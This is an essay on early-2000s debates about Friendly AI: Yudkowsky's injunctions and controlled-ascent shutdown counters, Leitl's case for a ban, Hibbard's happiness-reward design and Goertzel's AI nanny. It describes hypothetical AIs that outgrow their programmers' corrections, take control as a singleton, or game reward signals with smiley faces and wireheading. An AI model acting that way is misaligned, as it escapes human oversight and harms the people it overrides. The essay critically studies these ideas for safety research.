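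To find what humans share, he imagined laying everyone's preferences on top of one another. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. He defended the result with the example of two children dividing a candy bar. If one child wants all of it and the other wants half, the fair division is half each, and the greedy child does not get three-quarters as a compromise. Likewise, if 95% of people think that equal shares are fair, the other 5%, who each want the whole Solar System, should not change the outcome.

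This works for preferences that point in different directions, but if most people dislike the same small minority, their dislike adds up too. Yudkowsky could have answered that the AI would trace the dislike to false beliefs, or to a principle that people would reject if somebody applied it to them. But then the result would depend on which corrections the AI makes, as well as on what people have in common. He returned to the problem in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition.

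He thought different teams could produce somewhat different AIs, as long as the differences mattered very little to any individual compared with what everybody would gain from a Friendly AI. Nobody would then have much reason to fight over who built it. Bostrom later made a similar point about sharing the benefits of superintelligence.

### Injunctions and a slower takeoff

The design also included precautions for an AI that was not yet developed enough to judge for itself. One was the ethical injunction, a rule without exceptions of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed in 1999. His main example forbade the AI to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers.

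Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept this rule because it understood the reasons for it. The AI would reason that a future version of itself that wanted to hide something was probably faulty, and it would help the programmers keep a record of its thoughts that it could not alter. He acknowledged that the programmers might have gone wrong instead, in which case concealment would be Friendly. But he thought a faulty AI was more likely and more dangerous.

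As in 1999, the rule would lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than people. At that time, Yudkowsky had avoided making this an explicit exception. He now argued that an AI, unlike a human, would not be tempted to overrate itself, so it was probably safe to include an exception for superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". This removes the danger of vanity, but the part of the AI that estimates its intelligence could still be faulty.

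In a "controlled ascent", the AI would slow its own takeoff until its programmers caught up. Yudkowsky suggested a simple counter that he thought every self-improving program should have. For example, an AI that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself each day would stop improving itself and call its programmers if it reached 50,000 that they had not approved. If it still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down.

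In 2000 he had thought that an AI would not obey an instruction to pause. He now believed that it would accept a temporary pause if it knew that it was fallible and that the programmers might improve its Friendliness. But he expected the AI eventually to cross what he called the Bayesian Boundary, after which it could predict anything the programmers might say. Their words would then tell it nothing new and so could no longer influence it. It would instead act on whatever it understood they would have said for good reasons.

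The public would have a part in the pause only if society had become calm enough to watch without panicking. Otherwise, Yudkowsky wanted any project that found itself in a hard takeoff to contact the Singularity Institute's planned adviser on Friendliness, and he wanted the adviser to tell nobody else, including Yudkowsky himself.

### What the programmers still control

The design takes some power away from the programmers. A programmer cannot make the AI serve her by typing an order or adding a line of code, because the AI treats both only as evidence about what is Friendly. If she is secretly ashamed of a goal she gave it, her shame counts as evidence against the goal. A machine with fixed orders offers no such protection against a programmer's dishonesty or honest mistakes.

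However, the AI needs a standard for telling a correction from a corruption, and the programmers supply it. Suppose two teams build AIs with the same architecture, and each team leader later announces that the builders deserve a larger share of the universe than everyone else. One team has taught its AI to distrust self-serving conclusions, so the AI dismisses the claim as a bias. The other has taught its AI that people are entitled to what they create, so the AI accepts the claim as a moral insight it had missed. Both AIs have examined the reasons behind the claim and corrected their goals where necessary, but only the second now favors its builders.

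Yudkowsky listed much of what the programmers would have to put in at the start, including approval of altruism, dislike of rationalisation and circular logic, and a decision to become independent of the programmers. Most people would probably approve of the list, but the programmers would still be choosing it. He hoped that a system with these beliefs would judge itself and approve, but a system founded on the rights of its creators might approve of itself just as easily.

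He came close to conceding this when he wrote that the design would leave the programmers only one decision, whether the AI would be Friendly. That is still a great deal of power, and nobody outside the project could reliably tell what they had decided. Outsiders also could not correct the AI themselves. It would consider their interests but learn about morality mainly from its programmers, at least until it was intelligent enough to study humanity directly.

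The design therefore shifts much of the programmers' privilege to deciding what counts as a correction. This privilege is harder to abuse, because a selfish programmer would have to build her selfishness into the AI's whole way of reasoning and get it past her colleagues. But if she succeeded, her selfishness would also be harder to find than an order to obey her.

### Later standards

Yudkowsky soon revised the theory. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) presented a new proposal as an update to the part that describes Friendliness. He dated the information to May 2004 and joked that it "should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June".

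He also came to demand much stronger evidence of safety. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that designers should have an accurate model of their AI that gives essentially all of the probability to Friendly outcomes. The 2001 design falls far short of this. It is a set of overlapping safeguards, which he described in his 2002 reply as a strategy meant to work against anything he could imagine throwing at it, but such a strategy can still fail in ways its designer has not imagined.

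Researchers now call a machine's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility." *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes its definition from work by Soares and colleagues, and recommends corrigibility as an alternative to giving a machine all of human morality. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a strict version, in which people can change any of the machine's goals at any time. Yudkowsky's AI would instead accept correction because it was uncertain, so it would have less reason to do so as it grew more confident. A strictly corrigible machine would leave people in charge for longer, but somebody would have to decide which people could change its goals.

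## Whether a small group may build it at all, June 2002

Yudkowsky had designed Friendly AI so that its makers could not use it to rule. Eugen Leitl thought this left out the main problem, because a few people would still be deciding on everyone's behalf to build a superintelligence. They argued about it on the Extropians list in June 2002, in a thread with the odd title *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*

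A subscriber, sylvia m., had written that defining friendliness for other people was as "insidious and pompous and dangerous" as defining beauty or art. Ken Huck (2002), who quoted her on 7 June, answered that a society has to enforce non-violence. He recalled an outdoor gathering in Alabama in 1993 where two men started fighting beside a large fire. Most of the men nearby, many of them strangers to one another, pulled the two apart and held them until they promised to cool off. Leitl did not object to that kind of enforcement, and wrote the next day that the good part about enforcing a consensus was that "none of the players is omnipotent" (Leitl, 2002). Huck's crowd could restrain two men because most people there agreed, but nobody could restrain a superintelligence.

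### The despot proxy

Leitl's main charge survives as a quotation in the reply Yudkowsky (2002) sent on 8 June. Leitl predicted that "a very small group" would write "whatever they think is consensus at the time" into a runaway seed AI and then enforce it through "a despot proxy". The AI would be a tyrant acting for its programmers, even if they sincerely believed they were acting for everybody.

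Leitl had been calling the Sysop a despot since May. He estimated then that it would consume about 90% of a civilisation's resources, because it would need a warden for each person it watched, and each warden would have to be cleverer than the cleverest person. Yudkowsky replied that even if this was right, citizens would have 10⁵¹ bytes of memory instead of 10⁵², and would hardly notice the difference. By June Leitl was arguing about the Sysop's authority instead of the resources it would use.

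Yudkowsky agreed that the programmers should have no special say. He wrote that when the whole future of humanity was at stake, "ANY personal influence" was undue influence. But he thought Friendly AI solved the problem. On 9 June he called the programmers "sample instances of humans", from whom the AI would learn how to reason about morality, without learning whatever was peculiar to them. If Leitl turned out to be saner than Yudkowsky, the AI would have no reason to listen to Yudkowsky instead, whoever had built it.

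The few people who choose to build a superintelligence are not typical of humanity, and under the 2001 design they still had to supply the standard for correcting their own mistakes. Yudkowsky had argued in May that they did not need to specify Friendliness completely, only to refer to it unambiguously. For example, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people could refer to its truth or falsity without knowing which it was. But people do not agree on what would count as discovering the right morality, whereas mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof.

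Leitl answered on 9 June that he did not trust Yudkowsky to build a runaway seed AI, Friendly or otherwise, and added, "Nor do I trust anybody who goes on two legs with this." Yudkowsky told him to turn the problem over to a Friendly AI. This did not address Leitl's objection, because people would have to build the Friendly AI first.

Yudkowsky also denied that a Friendly AI had to be a singleton. He said on 8 June that his team would build an AI that could serve as one "if necessary". The team would leave that decision to the AI because he considered it too important for human-level minds. Leitl replied that anyone who builds an AI that makes the decision has also made a decision. He was right, because if an AI can take control whenever it thinks it should, people are already in its power, even if it never does so.

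Another subscriber, Michael Roy Ames (2002), thought the critics were confusing Friendly AI, which was a design, with the Sysop, which was one speculation among "kajillions" about what such an AI might do. This was a fair criticism of Leitl, who kept asking where the "enforcer" would get its rules. Yudkowsky had withdrawn the Sysop six months before and wished he had never brought it up. But his prediction that a Friendly AI might choose such an arrangement still gave critics reason to worry.

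### Whether absolute enforcement is evil

Leitl said he objected less to the rules than to how the AI would enforce them. He argued that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", whatever the character of the AI in charge.

Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between blocking a shot aimed at him and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that blocking it worked better and involved no retribution. Modern societies imperfectly outlaw slavery by threatening to punish it, and he could not see why making it impossible would be worse.

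Leitl had described a "hard" block, which stops an action, and a "soft" one, which changes a person's plans so that he never attempts it. He had said that the difference did not matter for his argument. Yudkowsky thought the hard block was fine, but he shared Leitl's objection to the soft one, which he called "entirely evil".

Yudkowsky was more persuasive about murder and slavery. A physical block protects the victim without punishing the attacker, and it is hard to see what anyone loses if murder is impossible. But imperfect enforcement is valuable when the law is bad. In the 1850s, American law required people to return escaped slaves to their owners, and some slaves reached freedom because officials could not enforce it everywhere. If the law had been as unbreakable as a law of physics, none of them would have. Absolute enforcement is therefore only as good as the rules being enforced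 and the means of correcting them.

Leitl wrote that a consensus is useful because it adapts, and that enforcing a fixed one leads to stagnation. Yudkowsky answered that the AI's rules would not be fixed, because it would learn how people improve their moral opinions. But as with the Sysop, only the AI could change them. He told Leitl that a Friendly AI would presumably read his post one day and recognise whichever of their arguments was better, which meant that an AI with absolute power would judge Leitl's case against such power.

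Leitl's preferred future was harsh too. He accepted that people who refused to upload might become "godfood", or raw material for more advanced beings. He regarded this as the result of an informed choice, with "no iron fist involved". But he counted only the restrictions that a ruler imposes, and people are also less free when their neighbours can use them as raw material.

### The case for a ban

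Leitl treated how to stop other people from building a seed AI as a separate question. He did not oppose AI in the long run, but he wanted to prevent a runaway AI during what he called the window of vulnerability, while people were still slow biological creatures living on one planet. In March 2002 he said the window would close once there were between a million and a billion uploads, preferably living away from Earth.

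In September 2000 Leitl had proposed strict quarantine for research that used artificial evolution to write programs. He said that if somebody was about to build a superhuman AI despite a universal moratorium, "I would nuke him without a second thought." Yudkowsky replied that this rule would let anyone murder the developers of a technology they feared, and would let him kill Leitl for slowing down AI. Two days later Leitl admitted that enforcement would be oppressive and violent, and that beyond an early point it would do more harm than good. He hoped that researchers would regulate themselves.

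By March 2002 Leitl had a milder and more detailed plan. He wanted nobody to make an AI "any smarter than a chimp or a dog" until people were ready. Authorities would track AI researchers and sales of computer clusters, and governments would fund uploading and space settlement. He did not like half of it himself. Samantha Atkins (2002) objected that freedom mattered more than tracking everything "that might be a little scary". Dan Clemmensen thought there were far too many computer scientists to watch, and that a bureaucracy large enough to try would be corruptible. Leitl answered that governments already regulated work on recombinant DNA, most strictly when it involved dangerous germs, and that biology had kept advancing.

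He compared a runaway AI to a crystal that starts to form around a speck of dust. He wanted to reduce the number of specks and slow the growth, but did not promise complete safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 projects each have a 0.1% chance per year of producing a runaway AI. The chance that at least one does so within twenty years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If a ban closes 90 of them, the chance falls to about 18%. A ban that misses some projects can therefore still delay a runaway AI considerably.

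Yudkowsky answered that a ban would stop the wrong projects, slowing universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Lee Corbin, whom Leitl quoted on 8 June, had a similar worry. Corbin feared that the first team to succeed would do so because it had left out the "touchy-feely stuff" that might save his skin, and he wanted to encourage people who put it in.

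Suppose that the ten projects that survive the ban would all end in disaster, that half of the other 90 would have ended well, and that the first runaway AI determines the outcome. The ban then cuts the chance of disaster within twenty years from about 48% to 18%, but it also eliminates a 39% chance of a good outcome. The careless projects are no more likely to build a runaway AI in any given year, but with the careful projects closed, no friendly AI will arrive first to stop them. The ban is worthwhile if people use the extra time to make themselves safer, and a mistake if they merely wait until one of the ten builds its AI or some other catastrophe occurs.

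Leitl wanted to use the time for uploading, which was the weak part of his plan. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have enough computing power to upload millions of people before somebody built an AI with "computing power just lying around in the basement". Leitl himself had written in May 2001 that there were reasons to suspect AI was easier than uploading, so his plan would require holding back AI until the harder technology was finished.

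Smigrodzki (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, found Leitl's idea more appealing but thought Yudkowsky was right. He asked how many policemen and soldiers a ban would need. On 13 June Leitl suggested making software companies liable for insecure products, monitoring network traffic, tracking researchers and hardware purchases, and containing dangerous research. Smigrodzki replied that most AI researchers planned to work on local machines, so network controls would hardly slow them. He expected a desktop computer to match the human brain by 2020, and thought a ban would then require surveillance of every computer and programmer, and either political unification with China and Russia or a nuclear war against them.

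Leitl thought a ban would be much less burdensome because he expected AI to need enormous machines. He did not believe that a team could write one by hand. Somebody would have to evolve it by brute force, in a facility as hard to hide as a large biological laboratory, and he did not expect this for decades. The burden of a ban therefore depended on how much hardware AI would need. Inspectors could find huge facilities, but only a police state could stop AI that ran on a desktop computer.

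Smigrodzki asked why Leitl was outraged by Yudkowsky's project if nobody could build an AI any time soon. Leitl conceded that no current attempt was a threat, but said the ideas were dangerous because they might inspire more capable people. Hal Finney had already complained that both men assumed rapid progress in AI, for which he saw little evidence.

Yudkowsky did not believe that governments could regulate AI well. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) quotes a prediction from the 2001 design document that any rules passed by Congress would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about restraint and now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence, as *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts.

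### Who has to prove what

Leitl said he did not have to prove anything, because Yudkowsky was the one trying to change all the rules, and in an extremely dangerous way. He told Yudkowsky that "the ball is strictly in your court". Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis", replying that he could just as easily say that Leitl was proposing a new regulation and had to justify it.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that not building the AI is also dangerous. In October 2000 Leitl had reasoned that wrongly bombing a laboratory would kill some researchers, whereas a mistake by the researchers would kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's mistake could kill everyone too, because it might stop the AI that would have saved them from runaway nanotechnology.

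To compare building now with waiting, let *a* be the chance that an AI built now turns out well, *w* the chance that one built later does, and *d* the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Waiting is better if

(1 − *d*) × *w* > *a*

If *a* is 50% and *d* is 20%, waiting is better only if it raises the chance of success above 62.5%. Yudkowsky was therefore right that caution is not automatically safer. But nobody knew these numbers, and people who wait too long can usually change their minds until a disaster happens, whereas people who release a hostile superintelligence cannot. Together, these are a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the irreversible step.

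The builders would also have to convince someone outside their team. In October 2000 Yudkowsky had listed the evidence he would want before going ahead. The AI should give friendly answers in ambiguous cases, stay Friendly through at least one unaided change in its philosophy or design, and become clearly more altruistic than its programmers and wiser about what altruism was. These tests are sensible, but the team judging the results would be the one that had spent years on the project.

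Once Leitl asked for police powers, he too had a burden of proof. When Leitl was talking about bombs, Finney pointed out how many things had to be true before a laboratory threatened humanity. The research had to produce an AI, which had to keep improving without hitting a bottleneck, want to wipe people out and be able to do it. How much proof Leitl needed depended on what he wanted to do. A small chance of extinction is enough to justify inspecting a laboratory or asking its owners to explain themselves, but killing them would require near certainty.

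### Objecting without an alternative

On 8 June, Yudkowsky demanded, "WHAT IS YOUR SCENARIO?" Leitl answered the next day that he had no specific one, since he was "just a monkey". Yudkowsky said he could not choose between two plans if Leitl offered only one, and asked for a concrete account of how millions of people would upload before anyone built a seed AI.

He knew of one such account, which Leitl had sketched in an online chat. A few uploads would refuse to enhance themselves, copy millions of other people into computers, scatter them across the Solar System and only then allow intelligence to grow. Leitl now called this an ad hoc idea, too idiotic for general discussion, and denied that anyone would be uploaded by force. Yudkowsky concluded that he had "not one offered solution", which was unfair, because Leitl had posted his list of measures to the same email list three months earlier.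 But those measures ended with "a small initial group" of uploads regulating everyone else, and Leitl did not explain why he trusted this group when he trusted no human.

His inconsistency weakens his plan, but it does not give Yudkowsky's team any authority. A patient can refuse an operation without suggesting another treatment, and the surgeon may not operate just because the patient has no better idea. The lack of an alternative does matter when deciding whether somebody should act without authority in an emergency. If everyone will otherwise die, perhaps they should, just as a passer-by may break into a burning house to rescue people. But Yudkowsky's emergency was a forecast by the people who wanted to build the AI, not a fire they could point to.

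### Consent to the outcome and consent to the attempt

Ames wrote that a Friendly AI would do nothing to people without their consent. Yudkowsky's replies also mostly described life once the AI existed: it would favour nobody, it might not rule, and it would block only attacks. People might well agree to that outcome, but nobody had asked them to agree to the attempt, which might kill them. The AI could not ask them either, because it would not exist until its makers had taken the risk. A sick man may want to be cured and still refuse an untested drug, and a doctor who gives it to him in his sleep wrongs him even if it works.

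Robin Hanson had raised this objection in September 2000, in the thread *Eugene's nuclear threat*. Yudkowsky was willing to trust the engineers who built the first AI, but not the pooled human judgement of Bokov's Earthweb. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to impose on people "the choice they wouldn't choose for themselves". Yudkowsky answered that he would no more let scientists run the planet than anyone else, and that building a Friendly AI "isn't 'running' anything". He expected about 80% of AI scientists and 70% of people in the street to have good intentions. He would trust one successful team to make one AI, but not a thousand teams to make a thousand AIs. None of this answers Hanson's objection, because a team with excellent intentions can still expose people to a danger they would have refused.

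It is harder to say whose consent would be enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could make a moral error, or have no right to impose its view on the rest. A small team that has asked nobody still has a much weaker claim than such a majority. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person veto any AI or any ban. Leitl's ban would also bind billions of people who had not chosen it, including some who would die waiting for technology that might have saved them. Its opponents could at least keep campaigning to repeal it.

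Yudkowsky had argued in 2000 that voting and laws are for people who have to keep dealing with one another, and that an engineering decision made only once should be left to the engineer. But voters can repeal a bad law after seeing what it does. They would have no second chance with a superintelligence, so it is more important to ask them beforehand. The engineer may be the best judge of whether the machine will work, but that does not qualify him to decide how large a risk of death other people should accept for it.

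## Rival plans from Hibbard, Goertzel and the democratic transhumanists

Bill Hibbard, who wrote visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought elected governments should decide who could build a superintelligence and what it would want. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), he predicted that machines as intelligent as people would exist within about a century. Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI, wanted to experiment on modest self-improving programs and then consult the public. James Hughes, who taught public policy in Connecticut, wanted transhumanists to argue for their future through ordinary politics. None of the three thought a few programmers should decide alone.

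### Machines that learn from human happiness

Hibbard's design used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and must then work out which of its moves led to the result. Hibbard believed that an intelligent mind does this by building a model of the world and using it to trace the effects of its actions. In December 2002 he told Yudkowsky on SL4 that the key to human safety was "controlling the values that reinforce learning".

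He had described the mechanism in an article of 2001, in a passage that Yudkowsky reproduced five years later:

1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They build the finished recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine, which receives a reward when people are happy and a penalty when they are not.
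3. The machine learns to predict how happy people will be in the future, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treats those predictions as rewards too.

Hibbard called the result "unconditional love for all humans". The machine would not need a rule to feed a hungry family, because its model would predict that food would make them happier. He preferred this to fixed laws like Asimov's, which he thought were hopelessly ambiguous. He also wanted well-adjusted people to teach young AIs, under public monitoring and the kind of screening governments use for people who control major weapons.

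### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky thought this machine would kill everyone. On 29 May 2003 he wrote that a drug causing euphoria would satisfy its goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He expected the machine to seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard quoted these remarks the next day and answered that only a very stupid machine would behave like this. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and as its mind grows it connects them to a fuller understanding of who she is. Hibbard said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected any truly intelligent machine to learn that human happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work.

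The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on the risks of AI for a book that Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. On 5 June Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a smiley face would not fool it.

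Yudkowsky compared the design with a possibly apocryphal story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks, and it appeared to succeed. But the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet would have learned the same thing from the same photographs.

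On 12 June Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person. The question was whether it would count both as happiness. He imagined training a machine on three smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later the machine is shown galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. Nothing in the new objects shows that the smiley faces belong with the minuses. How the machine classifies them depends on the rule it learned, and "human smile" and "smile-shaped thing" fit the training examples equally well.

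Showing the AI a million more smiling people would not help, because both rules would classify them all correctly. Trainers could add dolls and drawings as negative examples, and Hibbard pointed out in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that even simple networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human ones. But trainers can exclude only the lookalikes they think of, and a superintelligence could invent others.

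Hibbard gave a better answer on 15 June. He wrote that people rely all the time on classifying things as others do, and that nearly everybody agrees on what a human is. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people about a category would learn to use it as they do. Yudkowsky had tried to counter this argument three days earlier by asking what would count as agreement. A machine might make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and treat each chirp as a human saying it had classified something correctly.

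In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face. The two assumptions are compatible, because knowing what people mean is different from wanting it. A student can understand what an exam is meant to measure and still steal the answers. Hibbard's machine would get its reward from the recogniser, and it could understand that something the recogniser scored highly would horrify people.

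Yudkowsky was therefore right about the danger, but he had not shown that it was inevitable. In 2003 he had called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal", and in 2006 Hibbard reasonably asked him for a general proof that reinforcement learning must end this way. Yudkowsky's examples show that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a superintelligence will behave, but they do not rule out training that could teach it the right rule. *Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, returns to the case and opens with the same quotation.

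Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, raised a different problem on 7 June. A machine that wanted people to be happy might find the pleasure centres in their brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would recognise this as long-term satisfaction with life, and that the machine wouldn't either. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. But Powell's objection is still serious, because people sometimes knowingly choose something that will make them less happy, such as nursing a dying parent, and a machine that values only their happiness has a reason to overrule them.

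### How Hibbard changed the design

On 7 June 2006 Hibbard repudiated the permanently fixed recogniser. In 2004 he had proposed a replacement with two groups of learning processes. One would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. The definition of a human could then change as people changed themselves, so a machine could accept an upload as a person. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. Continual relearning allows people to correct an error they notice, but only while the machine still depends on real people for its training.

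Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also changed the machine's goal from immediate pleasure to long-term satisfaction. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he wanted it to give priority to the least happy people, partly to stop a majority from enjoying the oppression of a minority. It would acquire more computing power only if it predicted a net gain in human happiness.

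Hibbard also changed how the machine would count the dead. Suppose a machine tries to raise average happiness on a scale from −10 to 10, and three people score 8, 8 and −7. The average is 3. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8, so the machine has a reason to kill him. Hibbard's solution was to keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score. The man's death would then lower the average to 2, so the machine has a reason to keep him alive, even if he is in agony and wants to die. Hibbard thought politics would have to settle questions such as euthanasia.

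These repairs address particular failures that Hibbard or his critics had noticed. Hibbard did not claim the list was complete, and he told Yudkowsky that he did not believe anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever.

He later took a more mathematical approach. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), he described an AI that would maximise a function expressing human values. He now said that the designer of any powerful AI should explain how it would avoid deluding itself or corrupting the source of its rewards, problems closely related to the one he had dismissed in 2006. He also suggested that the function could give some people's values more weight, for example to reward the developers. This was a surprising concession, because he had wanted to stop developers from building AI for their own benefit.

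### A law for learning machines

Hibbard thought the politics of AI mattered more than its design. In May 2003 he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. The owners of the large machines would choose the AIs' values, so a company would build an AI to make profits and a government would build one to gain political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, could force companies and governments to protect everybody.

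Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that Hibbard had misunderstood the danger. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that people who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to give it any were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide." If someone did know how, they could give the AI values that represented all of humanity, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that they would do something "so small and mean" as serving only themselves.

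The point about accidents is good, because a law about whose interests an AI must serve is useless if nobody can make an AI serve anyone's interests. The point about character is much weaker. Yudkowsky was giving up the idea that intelligence makes a machine good, but here he assumed something similar about its programmers. People who are skilled at building an AI aren't necessarily generous, and they may also have to answer to an employer.

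Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make the Singularity safer. On 29 May Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial reward. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

Hibbard proposed a strict and a milder way to regulate who builds superintelligent machines. Under the strict one, only a government project like the wartime Manhattan Project could build them, and it might develop several competing designs. The milder one would also license private projects, with inspectors working in their design teams and the burden of proof on the designers. Chips could detect when they had been connected into a large cluster and stop working unless the owner had a certificate. Police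 would recruit informers among outlaw programmers, and treaties would extend the inspections abroad. Leitl had wanted a ban until people were ready, but Hibbard thought a ban was impossible because people would want the benefits of AI.

Some of Hibbard's answers to the usual objections were strong. On 26 May he had argued that outlaws would have trouble hiding their computers and staff, and that a government project could far outspend them. But he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give voters time to become alarmed and legislators time to act. There would be no such time in a hard takeoff. He also listed developments that would upset the plan, including a program that reached human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second. Inspectors would have no reason to look at such a program, because it would run at one ten-thousandth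 of his threshold.

The draft law's worse fault was that it required one particular design. Experts would train a recogniser on faces, voices and body language, much as in the 2001 article. Three years later Hibbard himself rejected building in a fixed recogniser. A mistake in one laboratory's design endangers everyone only if that laboratory succeeds, but this law would have required every laboratory to make the same mistake. Legislators could have amended the law, but only if somebody found the fault before a machine became too powerful to change.

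Yudkowsky wrote that democracy "has known bugs" and that Congress did not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Elections at least give people a way to refuse, which the institute did not offer. But an American election represents less than 5% of humanity, and Hibbard relied on treaties and the spread of democracy to include the rest.

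Hibbard also relied on the public to control a government he did not trust. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he predicted that if the institute came close to success, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison for continuing or publicising it. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin engineer who faced this kind of trouble after trying to patent an encryption device in 1977. The same government might run Hibbard's safe AI project just as secretly.

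By 2015 Hibbard was less hopeful about legislation. He told Muehlhauser that the 1933 American banking law was 37 pages long and its 2010 successor was 848, because the banks' lawyers had helped to write it. He said AI companies would have lawyers too, and their AIs would be better at complicated details than any legislator. He still thought an informed public was the best defence.

### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

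In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) was also unwilling to let a tiny team decide, though he was not sure that American-style democracy was the best alternative. "Transcension" was his word for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. He saw two serious options: building an "AI Buddha" that kept improving itself and might transform the universe, or an "AI Big Brother" that kept the peace and prevented anyone from building something more advanced.

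The AI Buddha would follow what Goertzel called the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth. He thought a superintelligence that maximised only happiness might turn the universe into a single endless orgasm with no thought in it, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But he thought a machine that valued only joy and growth would probably replace human beings, who are not very happy and use resources inefficiently. He therefore added choice, so that people could refuse.

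Choice is only one of three values, however, and the machine has to weigh it against the others. Suppose that leaving the Earth to humans scores 6 for happiness, 2 for growth and 9 for choice, and that turning it into computers scores 8, 10 and 1. With equal weights the totals are 17 and 19, so the machine turns the Earth into computers. If choice counts double, the totals are 26 and 20, and the machine leaves the Earth to humans. Goertzel did not specify the weights. He added that when two beings' wishes conflicted, the principle would favour the choice that led to more happiness and growth. A superintelligence could usually claim that its own plans would do this.

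He preferred this principle to Yudkowsky's Friendliness because he thought it would last longer. A machine that rewrites itself many times might lose a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" or a complicated network of human feelings, but he expected something as abstract as growth to survive. Experiments with simple self-modifying programs could test this. Even if he was right, a principle may survive because it permits almost anything, and people who want protection need one that still rules out killing them.

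Goertzel openly doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living on Earth as they do now. He saw three options for the builders: lie about this risk, try to persuade people that it was worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion. But he also wrote that most of humanity was wrong to value belief in God, and that he had a duty to keep this belief out of any AI. It is hard to see how the public could freely choose an AI's values if the programmers had already excluded one that most people hold.

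The AI Big Brother, which Goertzel also called a "Singularity Steward", would be somewhat more intelligent than people but would not try to improve itself. He thought it would be much easier to build because its makers would only have to keep it stable. It would examine surveillance data for signs of dangerous research and might scan people's brains for thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Its main task was to stop people from becoming Powers, which Yudkowsky's Sysop would have allowed.

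In return, Goertzel imagined, people might live in small city-states of like-minded citizens, free from poverty and attack, with unlimited growth in art and mathematics. The steward could work slowly with chosen scientists on more advanced technology, and would allow a Transcension only if it and the vast majority of people agreed. But he thought a government or another power bloc would probably build the steward for its own purposes, and might then use the surveillance against its opponents and never create the city-states.

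Goertzel recommended research on AIs below human level, followed by a worldwide effort to explain the results. If self-improving AI turned out to be too dangerous, he thought people should build the steward. Otherwise, they should build the AI Buddha as fast as possible. This plan is more sensible than choosing in ignorance, but the experiments would use programs too limited to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky's mannequin machine would also have behaved well at that stage.

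### The nanny and the open network

In 2011 Goertzel developed the steward into a more definite proposal, the "AI nanny", and published a paper on it the next year. The nanny would be mildly superhuman, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would try to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened this work. It could not quickly raise its own intelligence or change its goals, and it would avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

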